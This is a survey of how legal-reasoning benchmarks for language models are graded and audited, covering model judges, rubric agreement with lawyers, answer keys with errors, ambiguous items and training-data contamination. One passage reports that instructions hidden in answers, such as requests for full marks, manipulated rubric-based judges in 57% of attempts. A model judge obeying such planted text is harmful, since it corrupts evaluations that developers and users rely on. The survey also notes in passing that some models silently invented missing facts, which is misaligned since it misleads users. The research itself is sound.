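Rubrics are hard to apply to answers whose reasoning differs from what the rubric expects. In the version of the case where Paul works abroad, a writer could defensibly find that he was still a member of the household. The exception would then not apply, and the writer could stop without discussing the other two conditions, which are worth 40 points. Keeping the total at 100 would penalise a sound answer for being short, but removing the 40 points would let a writer earn full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has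 to set a rule for such cases in advance.

Graders also need a rule for errors that follow from earlier ones, as they do with tax returns. German examination law forbids counting an error again in later steps, so a grader has to judge those steps by whether they follow from the student's earlier decision.

### How closely lawyers agree

Lawyers can give the same answer different grades, which leaves no single human grade for a model judge to match. In 1968, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means perfect consistency, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. On a German mock exam, graded from 0 to 18 with 4 as a pass, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. On another mock exam, a scheme that assigned points to parts of the solution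 reduced the spread between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94.

Many studies measure agreement between a model judge and a lawyer with *quadratic weighted kappa*. It squares the gap between two grades, so one error of four points counts as much as 16 errors of one point. It then compares the result with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two grades for each essay) / (average squared gap over all pairings of the two sets of grades)

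A kappa of 1 means identical grades and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a lawyer gives three essays 4, 8 and 12 points, and three model judges grade the same essays:

| Judge's grades | Gap for each essay | Gap over all pairings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 11 | 0.67 | 16.67 | 0.96 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 9.00 | 30.33 | 0.70 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 0.00 |

The second judge always gives three points too many. Its scores still have a correlation of 1 with the lawyer's, because adding a constant doesn't change correlation, but kappa falls to 0.70. The extra points matter in an exam, where they would turn a failing grade of 2 into a pass, but they don't change how models rank.

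### What a model judge needs to know

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders of 87 exam answers by German law students. The answers are private, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. Sixteen answers came from a five-hour mock exam on a public law case. A city had banned feeding pigeons, although the ban was not on the council's agenda, and a resident challenged an order to stop. The other 71 were take-home papers on a criminal law case involving a traffic offence, a false alibi and a police search.

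Each model graded every answer three times with each of four prompts. The simplest prompt asked for a grade with only general instructions. The others added instructions for the task together with a grading rubric, a sample solution or both. These are the kappas for two of the models:

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5, criminal | GPT-5, public | GPT-5.1, criminal | GPT-5.1, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
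| Nothing | 0.309 | 0.576 | 0.181 | 0.596 |
| Sample solution | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.151 | 0.470 |
| Rubric | 0.557 | 0.846 | 0.145 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.599 | 0.911 | 0.086 | 0.361 |

GPT-5 gained more from the rubric than from the sample solution, which makes sense because a perfect answer does not show how many points an imperfect one deserves. Most models improved similarly. Mistral Large 3, for example, went from 0.113 to 0.790 in public law when given both documents. GPT-5.1 got worse with every addition, so even a good rubric does not ensure that a model will grade well.

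GPT-5's score of 0.911 equals the agreement between the instructor who set the public law exam and human assistants who used the same rubric. But it is the best result among 27 models, on 16 answers to a single case. Chance has a large effect with so few answers. Random grades had an average kappa of 0.068, with a standard deviation of 0.365.

Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that the criminal law answers were harder to grade because they were more than four times as long and the task was more open-ended. The instructor wrote the public law rubric, but another legal expert wrote the criminal law rubric from the instructor's guidance, so its weights may not match those behind the human grades. There is also no figure for how well human graders agreed on the criminal law papers. If they disagreed widely, even an excellent judge could not have scored much above 0.6.

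Combining the grades of several judges can help. In public law, the median grade of three large open models reached 0.881 with both documents, while the best single model of the three reached 0.790.

### Grading people and grading models

The exam answers in GradeLegal came from students, but a benchmark needs a judge for answers written by models. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on both kinds of answers. The benchmark has 596 German exam cases, 581 from a journal for law students and 15 new, and 531 short questions about legal principles. For the exam cases, the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares each solution with a reference solution and scores it on ten general criteria, such as finding the issues, citing the right law and tying each condition to the facts.

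For the 15 new cases, the researchers also collected 220 solutions from people, mostly law students, who had two hours per case. A random draw decided whether they could use language models for a case. The judge gave these scores out of 100, with 50 needed to pass:

| Author of the solution | Average score | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 100% |
| People with AI | 65.7 | 88% |
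| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 | 67% |
| People without AI | 50.0 | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 37.8 | 20% |

Five human reviewers then graded 45 of the solutions, with three reviewers per solution, without knowing who had written them. Their highest and lowest scores for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average and differed from it by 10.8 points on average, so the judge was no less consistent than the reviewers.

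GPT-5.4-mini did less well on solutions written by models, where the correlation fell to 0.64. The researchers also ran a replacement test, which checks whether the judge is at least about as close to the other reviewers as the reviewer it would replace. GPT-5.4-mini could replace three of the five reviewers on solutions by people, but none on solutions by models. The five other judges they tried also did worse on solutions by models. The evidence is thin because there were only 15 such solutions, but grading them is what the benchmark uses the judge for.

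The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. Averaging over 581 cases removes most of a judge's random error, and the other five judges ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order. Neither averaging nor comparing judges would reveal a bias that all the judges share.

Evidence from Switzerland is more favourable to model judges. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,841 open questions in German and English from 340 University of Zurich law exams. Three models grade each answer against the professor's, and the lowest score counts, so a model benefits less if a judge from its own family is lenient. A test on 50 answers compared this panel with each of three legal experts in turn. The panel's score was closer than the expert's to the average of the other two experts' scores in 34 to 37 cases, depending on the expert.

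The Swiss experts agreed with each other only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.49. This makes the replacement test easier to pass, because an expert whose grades are often far from the other two experts' grades is easy to outperform. LEXam's long answers average about 250 words, so they may also be easier to grade than full German case solutions. GPT-5 scored highest in the study, at 70.2 out of 100, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 10.0.

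*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Chinese law using 254 guiding cases, decisions that the Supreme People's Court publishes as examples for other courts. A language model turned the central dispute of each case into a question, and an automated judge compared the answers with the court's reasoning. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of legal experts on 20 cases, clearly below the experts' correlation of 0.96 with each other.

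Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in CLAW with 84.8, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 83.3. These two models were also the judges, which could have biased the scores in their favor. However, both produced the same ranking, so DeepSeek-R1 placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above itself. The rubric scored reasoning, legal knowledge, structure, clarity and conciseness separately. All the models scored between 18.6 and 19.9 out of 20 on conciseness, while their reasoning scores ranged from 8.9 to 19.0. Giving much weight to presentation would have hidden most of the difference between the models.

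### Where model judges go wrong

A model judge whose scores agree well with human graders' on average can still make serious mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models write judgments for the exam that qualifies lawyers for Poland's public procurement appeals board. The official committee praised the judgments' style but failed every model and gave each one zero points for its use of legal provisions. A model judge received the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, it still gave three of these judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37.

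The grader may have treated a fatal error as one missed point among many. A rubric can prevent this by listing the errors that automatically fail an answer, but lawyers disagree about which errors those are.

Model judges are also weak at grading unusual readings. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), they graded Thai bar exam essays with the official answer and an eight-level scale. Thai examiners had split on a point that the grading rules left open. Nagl reports that 22 of the 26 model judges scored at or near the majority's view and none adopted the minority's, although it was defensible. A panel of such judges would look very consistent, but only because its members share a preference. In BenGER, the model judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference.

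Checking single points is easier than giving an overall grade, but it is still imperfect. In *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, a model judge and legal experts agreed on 79% of individual rubric items. Instructions hidden in an answer, such as a request for full marks, can also manipulate rubric-based judges, and did so in 57% of attempts in a study cited by Nagl.

Comparing answers in pairs may be a better way to rank them than using rubrics. In another study in Nagl's survey, practising attorneys graded model answers that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. The levels were artificial, and nobody had checked those rubrics against graded answers. Still, pairwise comparison seems to suit a leaderboard, where only the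 order matters, though it doesn't show what an answer got wrong.

### Correct decisions with incomplete reasons

Suppose a customer files an insurance claim late. The insurer has validly waived the deadline, but the policy does not cover the loss. One model rejects the claim because it was late. Another notes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Both decisions are right, but the first model's reasoning depends on a deadline that no longer applied.

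In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct decisions come with flawed reasoning. They gave six open models 904 prompts about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, and collected 16 responses to each. A language model extracted the claims from each response without seeing the correct answer. A program then checked whether the response used the required rules, judged every condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence and combined them properly.

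On average, 40.2% of the correct responses failed at least one of these checks. The rate ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for a small DeepSeek model. Three experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

The 40.2% may overstate the share of correct decisions that rest on bad reasoning, because the checks also require the reasoning to be complete. For example, a lawyer could reject a claim for lack of coverage and stop there, but this sound answer would count as incomplete if the reference also required a finding on the deadline. BenGER scores reasoning and results separately and found that the two rarely diverged, though its models sometimes reached the right answer despite flaws in how they applied the rule.

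Telling models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the average rate by only one to two points, so they were not leaving things out just because nobody had asked for them.

Model judges were poor at noticing the gaps. When a complete and an incomplete response both had the right answer, the best of 18 existing judges and scoring models rated the complete one higher 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even with instructions that spelled out what completeness required. A model that the researchers trained on their own labels reached 69%. These judges had no reference solution, unlike those in BenGER and LEXam, so the result mainly shows how much a judge depends on one.

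### Finding the issue and applying the rule

A rubric can also show which step of the analysis failed. LegalReasonBench has 50 cases, each with two to five assignments, such as a memorandum followed by a court brief. Practising lawyers built the case files and wrote 2,236 criteria, and three model judges sorted the criteria into the parts of IRAC. These are the shares of available points that five of the models earned, before penalties:

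| Model | Issue | Rule | Application | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

All eight models in the original report did better at spotting issues than at stating or applying rules. The gap between spotting issues and applying rules is too large to be due to chance for six models, as is the gap between spotting issues and stating rules for four. But each skill is graded on different criteria, and the ones for spotting issues, which make up only 7% of the total, may simply be easier. Scores from practising lawyers on the same cases would show whether people have the same gap.

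Part of the difficulty was finding the law. The models had to research it on the web in 22 cases, while the file contained it in the other 28. Scores for stating rules were 26 to 38 points lower when the models had to do the research. Models made mistakes even when the file contained the law. In a case about jury instructions, they had the relevant decisions but applied the wrong standard for reviewing the trial judge's ruling, and lost 30 points.

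The leading models also incurred about one in four of the possible penalties, compared with one in eight for GPT-6 Astra. They write much longer answers, with a median of about 10,600 words per assignment for Gemini 4 Argon, which leaves more room for both required points and errors. Doubling the length of an answer to the same assignment raised Argon's score by 18 points on average but slightly lowered Claude Opus 5.5's.

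micro1 has a commercial interest in these results, since AI developers are more likely to buy expert data if their models do badly on expert tasks. The finding about issues and rules does not obviously favour its products, but the low overall scores do. A panel of three model judges decides every criterion, and they agree unanimously on about 78% of them. micro1's reliability figures compare these judges with each other and not with lawyers, so they cannot rule out a shared bias.

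### Written answers or computed keys

A computed key, such as SARA's or OpenExempt's, gives the same answer the same grade every time. It needs no judge that might miss a fatal error or prefer long answers. Grading with a key is also cheap, but in LegalReasonBench the judges alone cost about $2 to $7 per case for each model. Nagl reports that each item in a Chinese benchmark of legal practice took experts about three hours to write, including the rubric, whereas a program can produce thousands of cases once experts have encoded the law.

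Written answers can cover the vague standards that benchmarks with computed answer keys usually leave out, and they test skills that short answers can miss. In an experiment Nagl describes, help from GPT-4 raised law students' results on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays. Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the same legal statements fell from 69% to 36% when they increased the number of answer choices from four to 32, so some of its success had come from having few options. Guessing is less of a problem when the answer is a dollar amount or a schedule of exemptions, which a model can hardly guess.

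A benchmark can sometimes expose wrong reasoning without an essay by including a second case. A model that treats moving out as the end of a marriage for tax purposes will call Nora unmarried whether Paul left on May 20 or July 20. She counts as married if he left on July 20, so a simple label is enough to reveal the mistake. But someone has to anticipate the mistake to write that second case, while a lawyer reading an explanation can notice one that nobody expected.

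## Ambiguous instructions, wrong answer keys and citation errors

A correct answer can lose credit because of a fault in the benchmark. The question may have two readings, the answer key may be wrong, or the grader may reject a citation that a lawyer would accept. These faults account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Those mistakes would cause 7% of the apparent errors of a model that is right 60% of the time, and 84% of the apparent errors of a model that is right 99% of the time.

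### A date with two readings

In OpenExempt's case about Megha and Dalia Joshi, the couple moved from Arizona to Wisconsin on "9.10.2021", which an American would read as September 10 and a German as October 9. Only the date of their next move, within Wisconsin, suggests that the American reading is correct.

In this case, the answer key, which lists federal and Wisconsin exemptions, is right under both readings. The Joshis filed for bankruptcy on March 7, 2024, so the 730 days that decide which state's law applies began on March 8, 2022. By then they had lived in Wisconsin for at least five months.

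A different filing date would change that. Suppose the Joshis had filed on September 20, 2023, and the facts did not mention the second move. The 730 days would then begin on September 20, 2021:

- If they moved on September 10, they lived in Wisconsin for all 730 days, and Wisconsin law applies.
- If they moved on October 9, they spent the first 19 days in Arizona, so the 180 days before the period decide the matter. They spent all of those in Arizona, and Arizona law applies.

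If the answer key were "Federal, Wisconsin", a model that read the date in the German order, with the day first, and answered "Arizona" would score zero. Any filing date from September 10 to October 8, 2023 would cause the same problem. Other dates could lead to larger errors, since "1.12" could mean January 12 or December 1, 323 days apart.

A date in this format is ambiguous only if its day number is at most 12 and differs from the month number, which is true of 132 days of the year. A program can find the affected items by solving the case under both readings of each such date. Writing the month as a word, as some of OpenExempt's other date formats do, removes the ambiguity.

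### Assumptions that fill gaps

A fact pattern can also omit a legally decisive fact. In the Joshi item, for example, both spouses own the cat, but their shares are unspecified. To handle such gaps, Servantez and colleagues have the model assume equal joint ownership and personal use by default.

The first assumption can change the result by thousands of dollars. Suppose a couple filed for bankruptcy in 2024 with a car worth $8,000, when federal law let each debtor protect $4,450 in one vehicle. If they own the car jointly, each has a $4,000 share and can protect all of it. If one spouse owns it alone, the vehicle exemption covers only $4,450, and that spouse needs another exemption to protect the other $3,550. Both answers would be defensible without the assumption.

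The second assumption matters because the federal exemption for household goods covers only things held mainly for personal, family or household use. If the Joshis used their Bluetooth speaker in a shop, that exemption would not cover it.

Assumptions like these work only if the facts show clearly when they don't apply. The Joshi item mentions a savings account in "the Debtor's name", although the case has two debtors. The ambiguity is harmless because the money belongs to a nephew. If it had belonged to one of the spouses, a model could not have told which one, or whether the phrase was meant to override joint ownership.

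A benchmark designer can find missing assumptions by asking two lawyers to solve the same items separately and write down everything they had to assume. If they made opposite assumptions, the item has two answers, and the prompt should state which assumption to make.

### A sample answer in the wrong format

Instructions can also be contradictory. OpenExempt's prompts require valid JSON, but the sample answers printed in the paper lack the outer braces. The sample for full schedules also lacks the inner braces that should enclose each citation and its dollar amount.

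The low rate of malformed replies is weak evidence that the samples lost their braces only in typesetting, because a strong model told to answer in valid JSON would probably add the braces itself. The answer keys in the same appendix have all their braces, so typesetting would have to have affected only the samples.

In any case, so few replies were malformed that the effect on the published scores is small.

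The released data store the format instructions once per group of 105 items, and Servantez and colleagues' loading program copies them into every prompt. A missing brace in those instructions would affect all 105 items, but one edit would fix it. Running every sample answer through the benchmark's own parser before release would catch this kind of mistake.

### Testing whether models notice missing facts

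Most benchmarks give no credit for a model's question about a missing fact, because their grading requires an answer. Several benchmarks from 2026 leave out facts on purpose and give credit for questions about them.

The data company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the SG-LegalClarify benchmark in November. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks what penalty they face for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, so a model that names a penalty immediately has to guess all three.

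Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions on ten areas of Singapore law. They left out facts that the answer depends on in 760 of them and also wrote a complete version of each of those 760, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. The model can ask a simulated user questions before answering, and a panel of three model judges grades the result against criteria written by experts.

Sehwag reports these results for 19 models, as the share of mandatory criteria met:

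| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Average | 53.8% | 63.0% |

Without web search, the models asked questions in about 61% of the scenarios with missing facts and in about 28% of the complete ones, where questions were unnecessary. They therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, but on average they asked about only 39% of the missing facts that experts considered relevant.

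Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion in 55.6% of trials, a wrong one in 32.1% and none in 12.3%. Part of the difficulty was finding the law, since models with web search met only 56.5% of the criteria for stating the right rule. Sehwag gives no matching figure for the same questions with all the facts supplied, so it is unclear how many errors came from having to gather the facts in conversation.

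Results are similar for American law. In *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), practising attorneys annotated 58 complete questions and 144 versions with missing information. None of the ten models tested scored above 0.46 at naming what was missing, on a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. Some models hedged on everything, while others answered after making up the missing facts without saying so.

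Models may fail to ask because they don't notice the gap, notice it but answer anyway, or can't think of a useful question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used general rather than legal questions, points to the second explanation. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but models rarely asked for clarification when they were just given a question to answer. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a bias towards that label.

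*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil law consultations, isolates the third explanation by telling models that they must ask questions. A model passed if it asked at least one relevant, answerable question in two rounds. Claude Opus 5 did best but still failed in 25.83% of consultations.

Such items need careful wording, because a question can reveal that a fact is missing. The instructions for writing questions in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian law, reject a question that asks "what critical fact is missing". They recommend asking whether a minister's direction is valid and enforceable against a man called Arthur. The model then has to recognise without a hint that the facts do not settle the matter.

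### An answer key from a government survey

LaborBench shows that an answer key prepared by experts can be wrong. Hariri and Ho (2025) built it for *AI for Statutory Simplification* from the US Department of Labor's annual comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. About six lawyers spend roughly six months on the comparison, and the 2023 edition has 86 tables.

The researchers converted the tables into questions, including yes-or-no questions about each state. One table, for instance, lists the states that define "employer" differently from the federal unemployment tax statute. The listed states got the answer "yes" and all the others got "no". If the lawyers had overlooked a state, its answer in the key would be "no", just as if they had checked it and found no difference.

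Hariri and Ho treated the tables as correct. The errors became apparent when *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three research tools on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. The tools were STARA, which uses a language model to search entire state codes, and commercial products from Westlaw and LexisNexis.

STARA answered "yes" to 181 questions for which the key was "no". The researchers compared all 181 answers with the statutes. In 135 cases the key was wrong. In another 44, STARA misread the law, and in two it cited a different state's law.

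The Department of Labor's comparison, for example, listed financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep unemployment benefits paid by mistake. But section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also lets people keep the money if they were not at fault and recovering it would be "against equity and good conscience", and in some cases where an employer caused the overpayment. A model that correctly included these two grounds would have lost credit for both.

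Correcting the key changed STARA's scores as follows:

| | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 92% |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The 135 corrections affect about 8% of the questions but account for about half of STARA's apparent errors. The corrections are unevenly spread across states. Michigan had nine wrong keys among 31 questions, while the audit found none for Arizona or Kentucky.

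Afane and colleagues suggest that provisions were omitted because states use different words for the same idea, relevant text can sit in definitions or cross-references, and keyword searches miss unusual phrasing. Earlier comparisons of STARA with lists of federal crimes and of reports required by Congress also turned up provisions that people had missed.

### How far to trust the corrections

Some of the corrections may reflect a different reading of the question rather than an oversight. On a question about retirement payments, the audit added 16 states, and it would be surprising if experts had overlooked that many. One was Colorado, where the statute reduces unemployment benefits if the person receives a pension to which a recent employer contributed. The researchers inferred that other pensions do not reduce benefits and changed the key to "yes". A lawyer looking for an express exclusion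 would have left Colorado out.

The auditors were not independent either. Hariri and Ho wrote the original benchmark paper, and Ho helped develop STARA. An outside lawyer could have reviewed the disputed answers without knowing which came from the tool and which from the answer key.

The audit also concentrated on disagreements, so nobody rechecked the statute when STARA and the key both had "no". STARA found about 87% of the provisions in the original key. If it found omitted provisions at the same rate, the 135 it discovered would be 87% of about 155, leaving about 20 that both STARA and the key missed. The real number could be higher, because provisions that are hard for lawyers to find may be hard for STARA too.

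The corrected 92% is not directly comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers corrected only STARA's score. Under the original key, Westlaw's tool scored 58% and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI scored 64%. On three questions the researchers checked for all three tools, STARA found seven states missing from the key, Westlaw found five and Lexis+ found three. If those proportions held throughout, correcting the key would raise Westlaw's accuracy by three or four points and lower that of Lexis+ by about one, because Lexis+ had often agreed with the key when both were wrong.

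The tools also received different instructions. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the explanations that accompany each question. Lexis+ accepted 5,000 characters and received the full explanations. Some of Westlaw's errors may therefore come from missing context.

Other false errors arise because STARA searched only statutes, while the Department of Labor's lawyers also counted regulations and official interpretations. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, people who seek only part-time work can qualify for benefits under rules that STARA could not have found because they are not in the statutes. Labeling each answer key with its type of source would let researchers exclude such questions when they test a tool that searches only statutes.

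### Kinds of citation error

A model can reach the right conclusion and cite the wrong law for it. Citation errors differ in how serious they are and in how to catch them:

| Error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong provision | A Michigan section on sharing information, cited as a power to deduct debts from benefits | Read the cited text |
| Wrong level | "§ 522(d)", when the wildcard is § 522(d)(5) | Compare the citation level by level |
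| Variant spelling | "AL § 25-11-14" for "Ala. Code § 25-11-14" | Convert citations to a standard form |
| Invented citation | A section number that does not exist | Look it up in the code |
| Outdated provision | A benefit formula that ended in 2000 | Compare its dates with the facts |

A citation to the wrong provision is hard to detect because the provision exists and often concerns the right topic. The Michigan section that STARA cited mentions both the state's unemployment agency and the food stamp program. But it only lets the agency share information with the US Department of Agriculture, and does not let anyone deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool made 20 errors on the same question, some by citing laws on child support debts.

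The audit itself seems to contain errors of this kind, with the wrong text attached to two citations. An excerpt labelled as Colorado law on part-time work has a history note in the form that Connecticut uses. Another, labelled as Utah law on unemployment benefits, mentions public assistance fraud and seems to come from the chapter on welfare. Both excerpts are illustrations in an appendix, so they do not affect the totals.

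Whether a citation at the wrong level of the statute deserves credit depends on the question. Section 522(d) contains the whole federal list of exemptions, so citing it does not identify the wildcard exemption. For Nora, the separated taxpayer from the first part, "section 7703(b)" would be a good answer if the question asked which exception applies, but not if it asked which condition Paul's departure satisfies. The prompt should state how specific the citation must be.

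A variant spelling of a citation is a grading problem rather than a legal mistake, and standardising citations before comparison solves it. An invented citation is serious but easy to catch with a complete copy of the code. Afane and colleagues mention more than 400 court cases worldwide with citations or statutes that AI tools, mostly consumer chatbots, had made up. Nobody knows how many filings were correct, so this count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

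Hariri and Ho measured how often models cite the right section, using a small sample. They asked models to choose a citation from five sections that a search program had found. LaborBench's answer key has no citations because the Department of Labor had not published any for its tables, so the researchers checked 30 answers by hand. The right section was among the five in 93% of cases, and the model chose it in 73%. With only 30 answers, the true figure for the models' choices could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%.

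Even when the model cited the right section, its yes-or-no answer was wrong about a fifth of the time, so answers and citations need separate scores.

### Provisions that have changed

A model can cite a real and relevant provision that is out of date, because legislatures often leave old rules in the code for cases that began under them. Section 1423 of Vermont's unemployment statute, for example, has one earnings test for benefit years that began from January 1988 to March 1993 and another for later years. A model that applied the first test to a later benefit year would get the answer wrong even though it cited the correct section.

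Many of STARA's 44 misreadings involved expired provisions that were still in the code. For example, its answer that Michigan bases weekly benefits on average weekly wages relied on text that covers only benefit years before October 1, 2000. However, the prompt did not specify whether expired provisions should count. Stating a date in every question, such as "on January 1, 2023", would have removed the ambiguity.

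Amounts also change. Nolo's *The Motor Vehicle Exemption*, a guide for the public, gives the current federal vehicle exemption as $5,025, valid until March 31, 2028. A model that applied this figure to one of OpenExempt's 2024 cases would be well outside the benchmark's 5% tolerance. It would be right to mark that answer wrong, because the prompt contains the older law.

A correct citation can also become wrong when a definition moves to another section, as happened for tax years after 2004 with the definition of "child" that section 7703 uses. A grader could store the dates for which each citation is valid and compare them with the date of the case. This would also distinguish outdated citations from invented ones.

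Benchmarks that edit the law create a similar problem. SARA's definition of an employer requires 10 days of employment, but the real statute, as Hariri and Ho quote it, requires 20. In the case where Alice employed Bob on 12 days, a model that relied on its memory of the real rule would get the wrong answer. Telling models to use only the supplied text makes the expected answer clear.

### Ways to audit a key

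Having a second person answer the questions without seeing the first person's answers catches slips and exposes ambiguous questions. In the Joshi answer key, the federal exemption for household goods covers the speaker, the cat and the wall hanging, but not the pistol. A second lawyer might argue that a pistol kept at home is a household good, in which case the designers would have to clarify the statute or remove the pistol. This check won't catch an error that comes from a mistaken belief both lawyers share, and answering every question twice doubles the cost.

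One way to check a computed answer key is to solve the cases again with different code. Xiao and Cai found OpenExempt's conflicting dollar limits by recalculating. The second program needs its own encoding of the statutes, because reusing the original one will repeat its errors.

Reviewing only the items where strong models disagree with the key takes less work. In LaborBench, this meant checking 181 questions instead of 1,647, and three quarters of the checks found a wrong key. The share of disagreements that reveal a wrong key depends on the model. On the three questions checked for all the tools, only five of Westlaw's 47 disagreements with the key were justified.

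Requiring several models to agree helps find errors in the answer key if each model is reasonably accurate. One of the three questions was whether a state offers an alternative way to count past wages for people who would otherwise not qualify. Westlaw and Lexis+ both answered "yes" against the key for Alabama, Missouri, Tennessee and Texas, but of these four, the key was wrong only for Missouri. Westlaw had answered "yes" for 49 states, so its agreement with Lexis+ was weak evidence of an error. STARA answered "yes" against the key only for Missouri and Wyoming, so Missouri was the only state for which all three tools did so.

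This method favours the models used to select the items, because only their disputed answers are rechecked. It also misses any error that the models share with the key. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the items on which the models and the key agree. Even if they check 100 and find no mistakes, up to about 3% of such items could still have wrong keys.

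## Leaked solutions

A model can answer correctly without applying the statute to the facts if it can get the solution some other way. The test items or their answers may be in its training data, which researchers call *contamination*. The model may have learned the real statute well enough to answer without the text in the prompt. Or the item may reveal the answer, for example because its facts come from a decision that also explains the outcome.

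### The tax case in the GPT-4 launch

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in a livestream on March 14, 2023. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman pasted in about 16 pages of tax law and seven sentences about a married couple, Alice and Bob, and had the model calculate their 2018 tax. He declared that GPT-4 could "do taxes", according to *BLT* (2023), a study of how models handle basic legal text.

In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) recognised the couple in OpenAI's example as their own invention. The example's seven sentences were copied from case 9, one of SARA's tax computations, including the percent sign that marks a comment in Prolog. The 16 pages of statutes were SARA's edited version, with the same paragraphs missing. Both the case and the statutes had been free to download since 2020. The file for case 9 gives the facts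 on line 2 and the answer, $10,598, on line 5.

GPT-4 answered $10,597.68, which is correct under SARA's statutes:

1. Alice earned $36,991 and Bob earned $41,990, for a total of $78,981.
2. Their standard deduction was $24,000, which leaves $54,981.
3. In SARA's section 1(a), the tax at this level is $5,535 plus 28% of the amount over $36,900. That is $5,535 + $5,062.68 = $10,597.68.

A real couple would have owed $6,216.72 under the lower rates that section 1(j) sets for 2018 through 2025, but SARA leaves that section out. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suspect that OpenAI thought the answer was right because it matched line 5.

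The answer key may have misled the presenters, but GPT-4 does not seem to have recited it, because line 5 gives a whole-dollar amount and GPT-4 calculated its answer to the cent. When the researchers restored section 1(j) and changed nothing else, GPT-4 correctly answered $6,216.72.

They also ran GPT-4 on all 376 SARA cases with the statutes in the prompt. It got 186 of the 276 yes-or-no cases right, or 67%. On the 100 tax computations, it declined to answer two, came within 10% of the correct tax in 76, and came within $1 in only 31, so case 9 was not typical.

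In the 22 computations where GPT-4 was furthest off, all the errors came from misreading the statutes and none from arithmetic. It made a similar mistake in a yes-or-no case about section 151(b), which allows an exemption for a spouse only if the couple does not file jointly. GPT-4 allowed the exemption and cited the couple's joint return as one reason.

These scores are out of date, since GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 computations exactly right when Jurayj and colleagues tested it in 2025. But case 9 has become harder to keep out of training data, because the livestream has over three million views and the article about it prints the facts and both answers.

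### Signs that a model has seen the items

Asking a model about a benchmark is the simplest test for contamination, but it proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to name the source. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, asked GPT-3 what SARA was, and it described a multiple-choice test for lawyers that the researchers had never heard of. They then showed it 20 SARA cases and asked where the text came from. It never named SARA, and its most common answer was the IRS website.

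Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a quiz instead. Each question has four versions of a SARA case and a fifth option, "none". In one round, all four versions are altered copies in which a language model has replaced a few words with synonyms. This round shows which positions the model tends to avoid. In the next round, the original case goes into one of those positions, and the model has to pick it out. The score corrects for guessing:

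score = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The score is (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), where p₁ is how often the model picks a position when the original is there and p₀ is how often it picks that position otherwise. If a model picks option B 91% of the time with the original there and 10% of the time without it, its score is 0.81 / 0.90 = 90%. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 90.5% and 92.0% across positions, and GPT-4o between 24.5% and 29.0%.

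The quiz may overstate contamination because a model that recognizes natural legal English could often pick out the original without having seen it. In one published question, three of the four altered copies use "equivalent to $0" where a lawyer would write "equal to". Newer models are probably better at noticing such wording, which would also explain why they tend to score higher. Running the same quiz on newly written cases would show how well models can do by style alone.

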